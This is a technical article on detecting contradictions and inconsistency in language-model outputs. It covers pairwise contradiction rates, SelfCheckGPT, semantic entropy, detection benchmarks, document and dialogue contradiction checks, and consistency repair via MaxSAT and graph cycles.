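Suppose a model answers the question "When did BSkyB launch its digital service?" ten times, giving 1998 seven times and 1999 three times. Each 1998 answer contradicts each 1999 answer, so 21 of the 45 pairs conflict, a rate of 47%. If only one of the ten answers differed from the rest, the rate would be 20%. An even split between two years would give only 56%, because answers with the same year still agree. A rate near 100% requires almost every answer to be different.

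Checking whether any pair of answers conflicts is much less reliable than measuring the share of pairs that conflict, because more pairs mean more chances for a false alarm. If the classifier wrongly flags 5% of compatible pairs, ten compatible answers, which form 45 pairs, produce about two false contradictions on average. If those errors were independent, 90% of such questions would have at least one.

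The formula also works for answers to several wordings of a question, but the result then combines random variation with the effect of rewording. To isolate the effect of rewording, the tester can subtract the rate for pairs with the same wording from the rate for pairs with different wordings, as with the repeat baseline for flips.

### SelfCheckGPT

Two long answers can agree on most points and conflict on one, so a single label for the pair hides a lot. Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023), in *SelfCheckGPT*, score each sentence of an answer separately. The version that uses an NLI classifier works as follows:

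1. The model writes a main answer at temperature 0 and 20 more answers at temperature 1.
2. A DeBERTa classifier takes one of the 20 sampled answers as the premise and one sentence of the main answer as the hypothesis.
3. A program turns the classifier's logits into a contradiction probability.
4. The sentence's score is the average of this probability over the 20 samples. The answer's score is the average over its sentences.

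Step 3 differs from the usual softmax because it leaves out the neutral label. With $z_e$ and $z_c$ as the logits for entailment and contradiction, the formula is

$$P(\text{contradiction}) = \frac{e^{z_c}}{e^{z_e} + e^{z_c}}$$

Leaving out the neutral label can change the score greatly. If the logits are 0 for entailment, 5 for neutral and 1 for contradiction, neutral is clearly the most likely label, and the usual softmax gives contradiction a probability of 0.02. Without the neutral label, that probability is 0.73. If the logits for entailment and contradiction are swapped, the probability without the neutral label falls to 0.27, although the pair is as neutral as before. Manakul and colleagues say that their formula keeps the score between 0 and 1, but the usual softmax does that too.

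Leaving out the neutral label may still help to find invented details. If a model makes up a prize in one biography, the other 20 may not mention any prize, so nothing contradicts the claim. With all three labels, the probability of contradiction would be close to zero, as it would for a well-supported claim, whereas with two labels it is often somewhere between zero and one. The two-label score therefore mixes contradiction with lack of support, and a tester shouldn't report it as a contradiction rate.

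Manakul and colleagues tested the method on 238 Wikipedia-style passages written by GPT-3, mostly about people. Annotators found errors in 73% of the 1,908 sentences. The researchers scored detection by the area under the precision–recall curve, which summarises precision across all thresholds. Flagging sentences at random would score 73.0. The NLI version scored 92.5, and a version that asked a language model whether each sample supported the sentence scored 93.4. Finding only the sentences with major errors, in passages that weren't entirely made up, was harder, and the NLI version scored 45.2 compared with 29.7 for random flagging.

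### Semantic entropy

Semantic entropy measures how widely a model's answers spread over different meanings. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, introduced it for short answers. The calculation has five steps:

1. Sample several answers to the question, typically ten.
2. Put the first answer in a group of its own.
3. Compare each further answer with the first member of every existing group, with the question attached to both. If each entails the other, add the answer to that group. If it matches no group, start a new one.
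4. Add up the probabilities that the model gave to the answers in each group.
5. Calculate the entropy of the groups.

If p(c) is the probability of group c, the entropy is

$$SE = -\sum_c p(c)\ln p(c)$$

The entropy is in nats because the formula uses natural logarithms. In an example from the paper, a model answers "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with 0.4 and "London" with 0.1. The entropy of the three wordings is 0.94 nats. Grouping the two Paris answers gives them a combined probability of 0.9 and lowers the entropy to 0.33 nats.

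Many services don't reveal the probabilities needed for step 4. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) also describes discrete semantic entropy, which uses each group's share of the sampled answers instead. If ten answers split seven to three, the discrete semantic entropy is −(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.3 ln 0.3), or 0.61 nats.

This number is the same whether the two groups conflict or not. If seven answers say "1998" and three say "1 October 1998", entailment holds in only one direction, so the three form a separate group. The table compares the scores for several sets of ten answers:

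| Answers | Contradiction rate | Discrete semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Ten say 1998 | 0% | 0 |
| Seven say 1998, three say 1 October 1998 | 0% | 0.61 |
| Seven say 1998, three say 1999 | 47% | 0.61 |
| Seven say 1998, one each says 1999, 2000 and 2001 | 53% | 0.94 |

The BSkyB question comes from Farquhar and colleagues, who observed this problem in real answers from Llama 2 Chat 70B. Some answers gave only the year and others gave the full date, so the method wrongly flagged the model as making things up on that question. A tester who wants to know whether answers conflict should use the contradiction labels, because entropy measures how much the content of the answers varies, whether or not they conflict.

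Farquhar and colleagues first split longer texts into claims. In a test on biographies written by GPT-4, a language model wrote questions for each claim that the claim could answer. GPT-4 then answered each question three more times, and the researchers calculated the entropy of those answers together with the original claim. Resampling whole sentences would have been misleading, because one version might describe a person's family and another their job.

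### What else affects the entropy

#### The number of answers

With few samples, discrete semantic entropy tends to be too low because some meanings never appear. A model that gives a certain answer 10% of the time will not give it at all in 35% of samples of ten. *Exposing Diversity Bias in Deep Generative Models* (2026) gives the main term of the shortfall for r possible categories and n samples as

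$$\frac{r-1}{2n}$$

With four possible meanings, this is about 0.15 nats for ten answers and 0.30 for five, although the formula is only approximate for such small samples. The measured entropy also can't exceed ln n, which is 2.30 nats for ten answers and 1.61 for five. Entropies from different numbers of answers are therefore not comparable. Contradiction rates can be compared, because their expected value is the chance that two random answers conflict, however many answers the tester collects.

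McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, adapt a correction from ecology, where researchers estimate how many species they haven't yet seen. If k meanings appear among n answers and f₁ of them appear only once, the estimated total number of meanings is

$$\frac{kn}{n - f_1}$$

In the last row of the table, k is 4 and f₁ is 3, so the estimate is 5.7 meanings. The formula fails if all ten answers differ, so McCabe and colleagues combine it with an estimate based on entailment probabilities. In all 20 combinations of model and dataset, correcting the entropy with the combined estimate brought the results from ten answers closer to a reference value from 100 answers. No correction removes the bias completely, because an unbiased estimator of this kind of entropy does not exist in general (*SENECA*, 2026).

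Kuhn and colleagues call their estimator unbiased, but the printed formula averages −ln p(c) over the groups with equal weight. For the Paris example, this gives 1.20 instead of 0.33. Anyone reproducing the method should weight each group by its probability, as in the definition above.

#### The order of grouping

The groups can depend on which answer comes first, because a classifier's labels aren't always consistent with each other. A classifier might treat "early October 1998" as equivalent to both "1 October 1998" and "October 1998", but not treat those two as equivalent to each other. If "early October 1998" comes first, all three answers join one group and the entropy is 0. If "1 October 1998" comes first, "October 1998" forms its own group and the entropy is 0.64.

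Kuhn and colleagues acknowledge this weakness but report that it caused no noticeable problem in their data, where most matches were clear. A tester can check for it by shuffling the answers and grouping them again.

#### The entailment model

Kuhn and colleagues labelled 300 examples from TriviaQA by hand and found that their classifier correctly judged whether answers had the same meaning in 92.7% of them. Even that error rate can matter when ten answers all mean the same thing, because the procedure compares nine of them with the first. If each comparison had an independent 7.3% chance of error, at least one answer would end up in a separate group for about half of such questions, and a single misplaced answer raises the entropy from 0 to 0.33. The actual share of questions affected should be lower for short answers, because many of them are identical word for word.

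The classifier is also less accurate when the answers are incoherent. On CoQA, a set of questions about short passages, its accuracy fell to 61% when the researchers raised the temperature to 1.5, because many answers were nonsense. They got the best results at a temperature of 0.5, which produced varied but coherent answers.

### How well the scores detect errors

Researchers usually judge these scores by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen right one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. In 2023, Kuhn and colleagues reported an AUROC of 0.83 on TriviaQA and 0.77 on CoQA for the 30-billion-parameter OPT model. On TriviaQA, the ten answers contained an average of 3.89 different meanings when the model got the question wrong and 1.89 when it got it right. In 2024, Farquhar and colleagues reported an average AUROC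 of 0.790 for semantic entropy across 30 combinations of task and model, compared with 0.691 for entropy without grouping.

Both methods do less well in a broader comparison. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 detection methods on 17 datasets and gave every sampling method the same five answers per question. The table shows the average AUROC, in percent, on question answering. Perplexity measures how low a probability the model assigned to the words of its own answer, and it needs no extra samples.

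| Model | SelfCheckGPT (NLI) | Semantic entropy | Perplexity | Best method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 73.7 | 62.5 | 76.0 | 82.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 69.8 | 66.0 | 71.2 | 78.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 62.6 | 59.0 | 66.6 | 80.9 |
| Qwen3-14B | 62.9 | 58.7 | 67.2 | 78.3 |

The best methods all read the model's internal activations and need training, so they don't work on models available only through an API. Perplexity requires token probabilities. When a tester has only the text, comparing samples still seems better than asking the model how confident it is. Averaged over all tasks, SelfCheckGPT's NLI version scored 67.9 on Llama-3.2-3B, compared with 58.0 for stated confidence.

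The ranking of the two sampling methods depends on the task. SelfCheckGPT did better on question answering and summarisation for all four models, while semantic entropy did better on scientific reasoning for three of them. On mathematics, semantic entropy was close to guessing for the Llama models, at 50.9 and 51.6, while SelfCheckGPT reached 81.0 and 76.6. A likely reason is that two written solutions rarely entail each other fully, even when they reach the same result. If all five solutions to each question form separate groups, every question gets a similar entropy and the score can't distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

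These results don't show that semantic entropy became worse, because Li and colleagues used half as many samples as the original studies, different models and longer answers, and had GPT-4o-mini decide which answers were correct. On Llama-3.1-8B, a trained method that estimates semantic entropy from the model's activations scored 81.0 on question answering, compared with 62.5 for semantic entropy itself. Either the activations contain other signs of error, or five samples are too few to estimate entropy well.

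### From inconsistency to error

If a question has only one correct answer and two answers contradict each other, at least one of them is wrong. Contradictions therefore limit how often a model can be right. Suppose any two different answers conflict, and answer k has probability $p_k$. As in the calculation of repeat rates, two samples then conflict with probability $D = 1 - \sum_k p_k^2$. The correct answer, with probability θ, is at most one of the terms in this sum, so

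$$\theta^2 \le \sum_k p_k^2 = 1 - D \qquad\text{and}\qquad \theta \le \sqrt{1-D}$$

If 42% of pairs of answers conflict, the model can be right at most 76% of the time, and if 90% conflict, at most 32%. The conflict rate doesn't guarantee any minimum accuracy, since a model whose answers never conflict can still be wrong every time.

In practice, consistent answers are more often right, but the strength of the link varies. Wu, Jiang and Aragam (2026), in *Is This Your Final Answer?*, compared four measures across 16 models and six benchmarks. They measured agreement between repeated answers, agreement between answers to paraphrases, the model's stated confidence, and a new score called cross-contextual consistency, or C3. To calculate C3, they put an irrelevant sentence on a related topic in front of the question. For example, a problem about the number of visitors to Buckingham Palace began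 with a sentence about tourists at a castle. C3 is 1 minus a measure of how far the distribution of answers moved. The table shows the AUROC on four of the benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Repeated answers | Paraphrases | Stated confidence | C3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (SVAMP) | 0.861 | 0.841 | 0.532 | 0.917 |
| Short facts (SimpleQA) | 0.792 | 0.773 | 0.490 | 0.823 |
| Common sense (CommonsenseQA) | 0.643 | 0.634 | 0.542 | 0.722 |
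| Statistics (MMLU) | 0.577 | 0.547 | 0.496 | 0.597 |

Paraphrases predicted errors slightly less well than simple repetition on all six benchmarks, possibly because of semantic drift. C3 scored highest throughout, but it uses 30 answers with an added sentence and 30 without, so some of its advantage may come from the extra samples. As defined, C3 would also in principle give a perfect score to a model that guesses at random, because the model's answers would have the same distribution in both conditions.

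Other detection figures depend on the error rate. Most of the answers on SimpleQA were wrong, so stated confidence scored 0.846 for the area under the precision–recall curve for detecting wrong answers, even though it was no better than guessing by AUROC. Repeated answers scored 0.924 on the same measure, only 0.078 higher.

### Stable false answers

All of these scores miss an error that the model repeats every time. In an example from Farquhar and colleagues, a model asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib sometimes named the correct mutation, KRAS G12C, and sometimes G12D. If it had answered G12D ten times, the contradiction rate and semantic entropy would both have been zero. The researchers designed their method for arbitrary errors, which change from one sample to the next, and not for errors learned from false training data. In a University of Oxford (2024) announcement of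 the study, Farquhar says that if a model "makes consistent mistakes, this new method won't catch that".

Such errors also put a ceiling on AUROC. If a share s of the wrong answers is completely stable, those answers can at best tie with right answers that are also stable, and a tie counts as half. Even if the score ranks every other error perfectly,

$$\text{AUROC} \le 1 - \frac{s}{2}$$

The limit is 0.90 when 20% of errors are stable and 0.70 when 60% are. Tan and colleagues found that as models grow, it is mainly the varying errors that become rarer, so the stable share s rises. This could be one reason for weaker results on newer models, although *OpenHalDet* doesn't test it.

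An early mistake in a long answer can also make later mistakes look stable. In *Reliability Scales Inversely*, Chakrabarti (2026) checked claims by four Qwen3 models against the web and compared the first unsupported claim in a run with those that directly followed it. Semantic entropy was 28% to 34% lower on the later claims, although they were almost four times as common (10,900 compared with 2,858). Chakrabarti attributes this to the model committing to a false claim once it has written it. The model's uncertainty about the next words then quickly returns to normal, while its predictions continue to differ from those of a stronger model.

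Chakrabarti calls this detector blindness, but the entropy fell by only about a third. The comparison also leaves out the entropy of supported claims, so it doesn't show how many of the later errors a detector would miss.

Stable true answers can be fragile too. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of Confidence?*, took 995 questions that a Qwen3 model answered correctly in all 30 samples. After they added misleading context, such as other agents agreeing on a wrong answer, accuracy fell to 33.8%. They propose a score that also tests the model on m related facts, about eight per question:

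$$S = \hat{p}_0 \left(\prod_{i=1}^{m}\hat{p}_i\right)^{1/m}$$

Here $\hat{p}_0$ is the share of correct answers to the main question and $\hat{p}_i$ is the share for related question i. Among questions that the model always answered correctly, misleading context lowered accuracy by 17.6 points for the 35% with the highest scores and by 28.8 points for the 35% with the lowest. Knowledge of related facts therefore predicts resistance to misleading context. Agreement between repeated answers could not predict it here because agreement was perfect for every question.

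However, the score gives stable false answers a zero only because the tester already has the answer key. Without a key, the tester needs another source of information, such as a second model or a reference text. When Manakul and colleagues replaced the 20 samples with the first paragraph of the real Wikipedia article, the version that prompts a language model improved from 53.2 to 65.3 on the harder task of finding major errors. The NLI version improved only from 45.2 to 48.1, so the benefit of a reference text also depends on how well the classifier uses it.

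## Contradiction between different statements

A paraphrase test compares answers to the same question, so it cannot find a conflict between answers to different questions. For example, a model might say that a company opened in 1998 and that it celebrated its twentieth anniversary in 2010. These answers can't both be true, but a paraphrase test won't detect the conflict if each answer stays the same under every wording. Two sentences in a report, a story or a conversation can conflict in the same way.

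### Regenerating a sentence from its context

Mündler and colleagues published an early method for finding and removing contradictions in 2023. Like SelfCheckGPT, it compares a text with what the model might have written instead, but it works on one sentence at a time and also repairs the text:

1. The model writes a text, and a program takes one sentence together with everything that came before it.
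2. The program asks the model to write that sentence again from the same context, covering the same detail, such as a person's birthplace.
3. An analysing model, which can be the same model with a different prompt, reads both versions and decides whether they contradict each other.
4. If they do, the analysing model rewrites the original sentence without the conflicting detail.
5. The program repeats this for the other sentences and then checks the revised text again.

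For example, if the original sentence is "Born in Leeds in 1950, she trained as a chemist" and the new version gives her birthplace as York, the revised sentence might be "Born in 1950, she trained as a chemist". This removes the birthplace even if Leeds was right, because the method cannot determine which version is true.

Mündler and colleagues found self-contradictions in 17.7% of the sentences that ChatGPT wrote in 2023, and their detector reached an F1 of around 80%. The 17.7% measures how often the model would contradict a sentence if it wrote that sentence again. A reader wouldn't notice these contradictions, since only one of the two sentences appears in the text.

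A model's explanation can also conflict with its answer. *Self-Contradictory Reasoning Evaluation and Detection* (Liu, Sanyal and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a sentence saying that a guard was a big fan of a writer "because he was the best at writing romantic novels". When asked who "he" was, the model answered that it was the guard, although its explanation said that the guard admired the writer's novels. When models answered 50 questions of this kind and then explained their answers, 28% of GPT-3.5's replies and 10% of Claude 3 Opus's counted as self-contradictory. These rates also include right answers with faulty explanations, which don't always involve a contradiction. GPT-4 detected the problem replies with an F1 of 52.2%, compared with 66.7% for people.

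### Comparing every pair of sentences

To find contradictions within a finished text, a tester can run an NLI classifier on every pair of sentences. A text of n sentences has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so doubling the length roughly quadruples the work and the number of false alarms. The table assumes that the classifier wrongly flags 1% of compatible pairs:

| Sentences | Pairs | Expected false alerts |
|---|---|---|
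| 10 | 45 | 0.5 |
| 40 | 780 | 7.8 |
| 500 | 124,750 | about 1,250 |

A story of roughly 10,000 words has about 500 sentences. Real contradictions are rare among so many sentence pairs, so nearly all of the classifier's alerts would be false.

Comparing only sentences that are close together reduces the number of pairs. If the classifier compares each sentence with the four before it, a text of 40 sentences needs 150 comparisons instead of 780. But this misses contradictions between sentences that are farther apart. *CONTRADOC* (Li, Raheja and Kumar, 2023) introduces a collection of 449 documents with a planted contradiction, and in 155 of them the conflicting statements are more than four sentences apart.

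Another option is to select promising pairs first. *LegalWiz* filters sentence pairs from legal documents, labels the remaining pairs with an NLI model, and has people check the candidates. The annotators agreed on 96.0% of their labels for contradictions within a document, with a kappa of 0.91. People can therefore judge the selected pairs reliably, at least in this material. But they never see the pairs that the filter discards, so any contradictions among those are missed.

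### Reading the whole document at once

A language model can instead read the entire document and report any contradictions, but the prompt must define what counts as one. *TVIR* (2026), which evaluates research reports written by AI systems, instructs its judge to count distinct contradictions without considering whether the statements are true. The judge is also told to ignore citation problems and changes of terminology, unless the terminology leads to a direct contradiction.

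ContraDoc, a collection by Li, Raheja and Kumar, has become a common test for this approach. They took news articles, stories and Wikipedia text, had GPT-4 write statements that contradicted parts of each document, and either inserted one or replaced an existing sentence with it. Annotators confirmed that the result was contradictory. The collection also has 442 documents without an added contradiction. In the original tests, GPT-4 did best among four models and could outperform people, but the researchers still judged it unreliable. Models found factual conflicts more easily than conflicts of emotion or opinion.

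A model can correctly say that a document contains a contradiction and still point to the wrong place. Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Improved Evidence Extraction and Metrics for Document Inconsistency Detection with LLMs*, therefore also measured how often the model quoted the planted sentence. They proposed a method called redact-and-retry:

1. Ask the model whether the document contradicts itself and which sentences conflict.
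2. Delete the quoted sentences and ask again.
3. Repeat until the model finds no more contradictions.
4. Pool all the quoted sentences and ask the model to keep only those that are really inconsistent.

The table gives GPT-4o's results. Self-consistency takes the majority verdict from several runs, and self-criticism asks the model to review its first answer.

| Method | Contradictory documents flagged | Clean documents flagged | Planted sentence found | Sentences quoted |
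|---|---|---|---|---|
| One direct request | 76.3% | 39.9% | 53.6% | 2.1 |
| Self-consistency | 78.7% | 29.7% | 55.6% | 3.0 |
| Self-criticism | 67.0% | 14.4% | 49.0% | 2.1 |
| Redact-and-retry, without step 4 | 76.3% | 39.9% | 63.4% | 6.4 |
| Redact-and-retry, with step 4 | 76.3% | 39.9% | 57.1% | 2.3 |

Repeating the request raised the share of documents in which the planted sentence was found by almost ten percentage points, but it also tripled the number of quoted sentences. The final filter removed most of the extra sentences, along with about two-thirds of the gain. Its prompt contained only the quoted sentences, not the document. Neither step reduced false alarms on clean documents, because the method keeps the verdict from the first request. Self-criticism reduced false alarms the most, but it missed more real contradictions.

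Tan, Zhang and colleagues also report evidence precision, the share of quoted sentences that are labelled as inconsistent. With the full method, GPT-4o scored 38.3% on documents it had correctly flagged. This figure understates its performance because ContraDoc labels just one sentence per document, while the prompt asks for sentences that contradict each other. A perfect reply that quotes both sides of a conflict would therefore score 50%.

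A false-alarm rate of 39.9% is high, but it would be hard to match with a pairwise classifier. The clean documents average about 37 sentences, which form 666 pairs. A classifier that wrongly flagged 1% of pairs independently would flag at least one pair in 99.9% of documents that long. To flag only 39.9% of them, it would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.08% per pair. Whole-document prompting also lets the model use context that a single pair lacks, such as whom a pronoun refers to.

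Models can have difficulty finding contradictions within a document. *Contradiction Detection in RAG Systems* (2025) tested how well models detect contradictions in documents retrieved by a search system. Their accuracy on contradictions within one document ranged from 0.6% to 45.6%, depending on the model and prompt. Contradictions between two documents were generally easier to detect.

### Reasoning and the stability of the detector

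Asking a model to reason before its verdict can improve one score without making it a better detector. Chen, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Think Wider, Detect Sharper*, ran Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B on ContraDoc five times. The table shows their verdicts on whether each document contains a contradiction:

| Model | Method | Precision | Recall | F1 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Direct answer | 58.5% | 18.3% | 27.9% | 52.3% |
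| Llama-3.1-8B | With reasoning | 51.8% | 70.1% | 59.6% | 52.1% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | Direct answer | 59.9% | 44.7% | 51.2% | 57.0% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | With reasoning | 56.9% | 54.1% | 55.5% | 56.2% |

Reasoning more than doubled Llama's F1, but its accuracy stayed close to the 50% expected from guessing. The model switched from mostly answering "No" to mostly answering "Yes", which raised F1 because the metric doesn't count documents correctly identified as having no contradictions.

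Reasoning also made the verdicts less stable. Two runs of Llama with reasoning agreed on only 58.5% of the documents. Its precision and recall imply that it answered "Yes" about 68% of the time, and two unrelated sets of answers with that proportion would agree on about 57%. Kappa is therefore about 0.04, so knowing the verdict from one run would barely help predict the verdict from the next. For Qwen, the same calculation gives about 0.25.

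Chen and colleagues point out that a model can look consistent without reasoning by repeating the same wrong answers. That applies to Llama's direct answers, which were "No" for about 84% of the documents.

They attribute the instability to reasoning that covers different sentences on each run. To address it, they first trained the models on reasoning from a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1, and then rewarded them for correct answers and for mentioning more of the document's sentences. Llama's accuracy rose to 62.7% and agreement between runs to 72.3%, which corresponds to a kappa of about 0.44.

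The results only partly support the explanation. On a harder task that also required the right evidence, the reward for coverage raised the share of sentences Llama mentioned from 24.9% to 84.9%, but consistency between runs rose only from 75.7% to 76.2%. Most of the improvement in consistency came earlier, when training on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning raised it from 59.6% to 73.4%. Both models are small, so larger models may behave differently.

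### Contradictions in long stories

Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Stories*, measured contradictions in much longer texts. They gave models 2,000 prompts for stories of 8,000 to 10,000 words. Their checker, which runs on OpenAI's o4-mini, combines the two approaches above. It reads the story with prompts for five kinds of error, extracts suspicious passages, compares those passages in pairs and records a quotation for each side of a conflict. The table shows some of the results:

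| Model | Average words | Errors per story | Errors per 10,000 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 with reasoning | 9,050 | 0.09 | 0.113 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5,584 | 0.16 | 0.305 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 8,929 | 0.37 | 0.520 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 3,724 | 0.15 | 0.541 |
| GPT-4o | 1,241 | 0.09 | 0.711 |

GPT-5 and GPT-4o made the same number of errors per story, but GPT-5's stories were seven times as long, so it made about one-seventh as many errors for the same length of text. Counting errors per story would have hidden this difference.

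These rates are far lower than the 17.7% of sentences that Mündler and colleagues reported, but the two studies measured different things. A conflict in a story is between two passages that both appear in the text. The story is also fiction, so the model can give a character any birthplace as long as it stays consistent. The lower rates therefore don't show how much models improved between 2023 and 2025.

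The number of errors rose roughly in proportion to story length, although the number of sentence pairs rises with the square of the length. A likely reason is that most sentences are unrelated, so each new sentence can conflict with only a few earlier ones. The checker may also miss more errors in longer stories.

The contradictory passages were often far apart. Passages with conflicting dates were an average of 29.7% of the story's length apart, or about 2,700 words in a 9,000-word story. The average gap was 31.0% for location errors, but only 4.7% for shifts in narrative perspective. A checker that reads a story in short sections would therefore catch the shifts in perspective but miss many conflicts of time and place.

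To test the checker, the researchers had a model write 200 stories with 1,000 planted errors. The checker found 55.0% of them with a precision of 88.4%. Two professional web novelists found only 17.1%, but they read all 200 stories in two days for a dollar each, so more careful readers would probably have found more.

The checker's high precision may not carry over to ordinary stories. Finding 550 planted errors at 88.4% precision implies about 72 false alarms, or 0.36 per story. These made little difference because each story had five planted errors. In ordinary stories, the checker reported only 0.09 to 0.37 errors per story for the models in the table, so its false alarm rate must have been lower for most of them. Some of the 72 false alarms may also have been real errors that nobody planted. But without a manual check of ordinary stories, the share of reported errors that are real is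 unknown.

Some of the reported errors also aren't contradictions between two statements. The categories include abandoned plot lines and changes of tone, and one example is a lady in Victorian London who takes out an iPhone. The researchers acknowledge that the checker can't distinguish mistakes from deliberate devices such as a surprise ending.

### Contradictions in dialogue

Checking a conversation requires fewer comparisons than checking a document if the checker runs after every turn. It only has to compare the chatbot's newest reply with the chatbot's earlier replies, so the twentieth reply needs 19 comparisons. The checker can skip the user's messages because a user and a chatbot may disagree without either contradicting itself.

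Nie and colleagues built the DECODE dataset in 2021 to train classifiers for this task. It contains conversations in which the last reply contradicts something the same speaker said earlier. The paper's title gives an example of a single reply that conflicts with itself, "I like fish, especially dolphins". They compared two designs:

- **Whole conversation.** The classifier reads all the turns as one text and gives a single verdict.
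- **Separate turns.** The classifier compares the last reply with each earlier reply by the same speaker and uses the highest contradiction probability.

Comparing separate turns worked better on conversations unlike the training data, including real conversations between people and chatbots. Training on DECODE also worked better than training on ordinary NLI datasets. One weakness of comparing separate turns is that a short reply may mean nothing without the other speaker's question. For example, "No" contradicts "My dog is called Rex" if it answers "Do you have any pets?", but not on its own.

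In 2022, Zheng and colleagues extended this work to Chinese with CDConv. They distinguished contradictions within one reply, contradictions with earlier replies, and role confusion, in which a chatbot speaks as if it were the user. In 2024, Wen and colleagues added explanations of where each contradiction lies and had language models rewrite the conversation to remove it. A checker for modern assistants must also allow for legitimate changes, such as when a model corrects a mistake that the user pointed out.

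### Logically linked questions

A tester can also create conflicts to look for by asking questions whose answers constrain each other. The most common links are these:

| Link | Answers that conflict |
|---|---|
| Negation | "Is the shop open?" Yes. "Is the shop closed?" Yes. |
| Implication | "Is Rex a dog?" Yes. "Is Rex an animal?" No. |
| Symmetry | "Is Ann married to Bob?" Yes. "Is Bob married to Ann?" No. |
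| Transitivity | "Is A older than B?" Yes. "Is B older than C?" Yes. "Is A older than C?" No. |

Instead of flips, the tester counts violations of the rule. For an implication, only some answers can break it. If the model says that Rex is not a dog, either answer about whether Rex is an animal is acceptable. The violation rate should therefore use only the cases in which the model accepted the first statement:

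$$V = P(\text{rejects } B \mid \text{accepts } A), \qquad \text{where } A \text{ implies } B$$

Without this restriction, a model could lower its violation rate by answering "No" to every first question.

As with paraphrases, the links between statements can be wrong. "Rex is a bird" doesn't strictly imply "Rex can fly", because Rex could be a penguin. Some relations also look symmetric but aren't. If Ann is Bob's sister, Bob may be her brother.

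### Finding the best consistent set of answers

BeliefBank (Kassner et al., 2021) and ConCoRD (Mitchell et al., 2022) choose which of several conflicting answers to reject by weighing the model's confidence in each answer against the links between answers. BeliefBank takes these links from a prepared set of rules, such as "every dog is a mammal". ConCoRD gets them from an NLI classifier, so it doesn't need rules for each topic.

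Both treat the choice as a weighted MaxSAT problem. A satisfiability problem, or SAT, asks whether there is a way to mark each statement true or false that obeys every rule. Weighted MaxSAT allows the solution to break rules, but each broken rule adds a penalty, and a program called a solver looks for the lowest total. In simplified form, the solver minimises

$$\text{penalty} = \sum_i w_i\,\mathbf{1}[\text{answer } i \text{ changed}] + \sum_{i<j} v_{ij}\,\mathbf{1}[\text{link } ij \text{ broken}]$$

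Here w is the model's confidence in an answer and v is the strength of a link. The real systems also adjust the balance between the two.

Suppose a model accepts three statements: "A bat is a bird" with a confidence of 0.8, "A bat is a mammal" with 0.6 and "A bat has fur" with 0.7. The first statement conflicts with each of the others, and each of these two links has a strength of 1. There are eight possible solutions:

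| Statements rejected | Penalty for changed answers | Penalty for broken links | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 2 | 2.0 |
| Mammal | 0.6 | 1 | 1.6 |
| Fur | 0.7 | 1 | 1.7 |
| Bird | 0.8 | 0 | **0.8** |
| Mammal and fur | 1.3 | 0 | 1.3 |
| Bird and mammal | 1.4 | 0 | 1.4 |
| Bird and fur | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 |
| All three | 2.1 | 0 | 2.1 |

The best solution rejects "A bat is a bird", although the model was most confident about it. With only the bird and mammal statements, the solver would have rejected "mammal", with a penalty of 0.6. The statement about fur changes the result because it also conflicts with "bird".

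The result also depends on the strength of the links. If an NLI classifier gave the conflict between "bird" and "fur" a strength of only 0.1, rejecting only "mammal" would add a penalty of 0.7, and the solver would keep the false statement that a bat is a bird.

The solver can also reject a true statement. Suppose the model believes that a bat is a mammal with a confidence of 0.8, that it is a bird with 0.6, and that it lays eggs with 0.7. If the first statement conflicts with each of the other two, the numbers are the same as before, and the solver rejects the only true statement. The method works best when errors are scattered among mostly correct answers.

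That condition seems to have held well enough in the original tests. BeliefBank improved the accuracy and consistency of its model's answers about plants and animals, particularly when it also reminded the model of relevant earlier answers. ConCoRD raised the accuracy of LXMERT, a model that answers questions about images, by five percentage points on a set of linked questions. Neither result shows how much current models, which are far stronger, would gain.

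### Conflicts that appear only in sets

Some contradictions escape every pairwise check. Take these three statements:

- A is taller than B.
- B is taller than C.
- C is taller than A.

The three statements are contradictory only as a full set. Any two of them can be true together, so a perfect NLI classifier would label all three pairs neutral. Checking every group of three would catch this contradiction, but 40 statements form 9,880 such groups, and four or more statements can conflict even if every group of three is compatible.

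For comparisons such as age, height or position, a tester can find contradictions with a graph instead of checking groups of answers. Each item is a point, and each answer is an arrow, for instance from the taller item to the shorter. If following the arrows leads back to the starting point, the answers in that cycle can't all be true. Tarjan's 1972 algorithm finds all groups of points connected by cycles in time proportional to the size of the graph.

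Lin, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks*, used graphs to test 12 models. They asked for every comparison among 20 dated items, in both directions, and looked for an order that fitted as many answers as possible. With N items, their score is

$$I = \frac{\text{number of answers that go against the order}}{N(N-1)/2}$$

For 20 items, the denominator is 190. Finding the order with the fewest violations is computationally hard, so they used an approximation, and the true minimum may be lower than the reported score. The table shows the results for three sets of dates:

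| Model | Art | Ancient | Recent |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.7% | 9.5% | 1.1% |
| GPT-4o | 4.2% | 13.7% | 1.1% |
| o4-mini | 14.7% | 14.7% | 3.7% |
| Llama-3-8B | 23.9% | 25.9% | 27.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 21.2% | 57.1% | 63.0% |

No model was fully consistent across all the tasks. Neither size nor reasoning guaranteed a good score. The large Qwen3 model did worse than Llama-3-8B on two of the three sets, and o4-mini, a reasoning model, did worse than GPT-4o on all three. Because the tests covered each pair in both directions, the scores also include simple conflicts between two answers, such as A before B and B before A, so they don't show how many conflicts a pairwise check would have missed.

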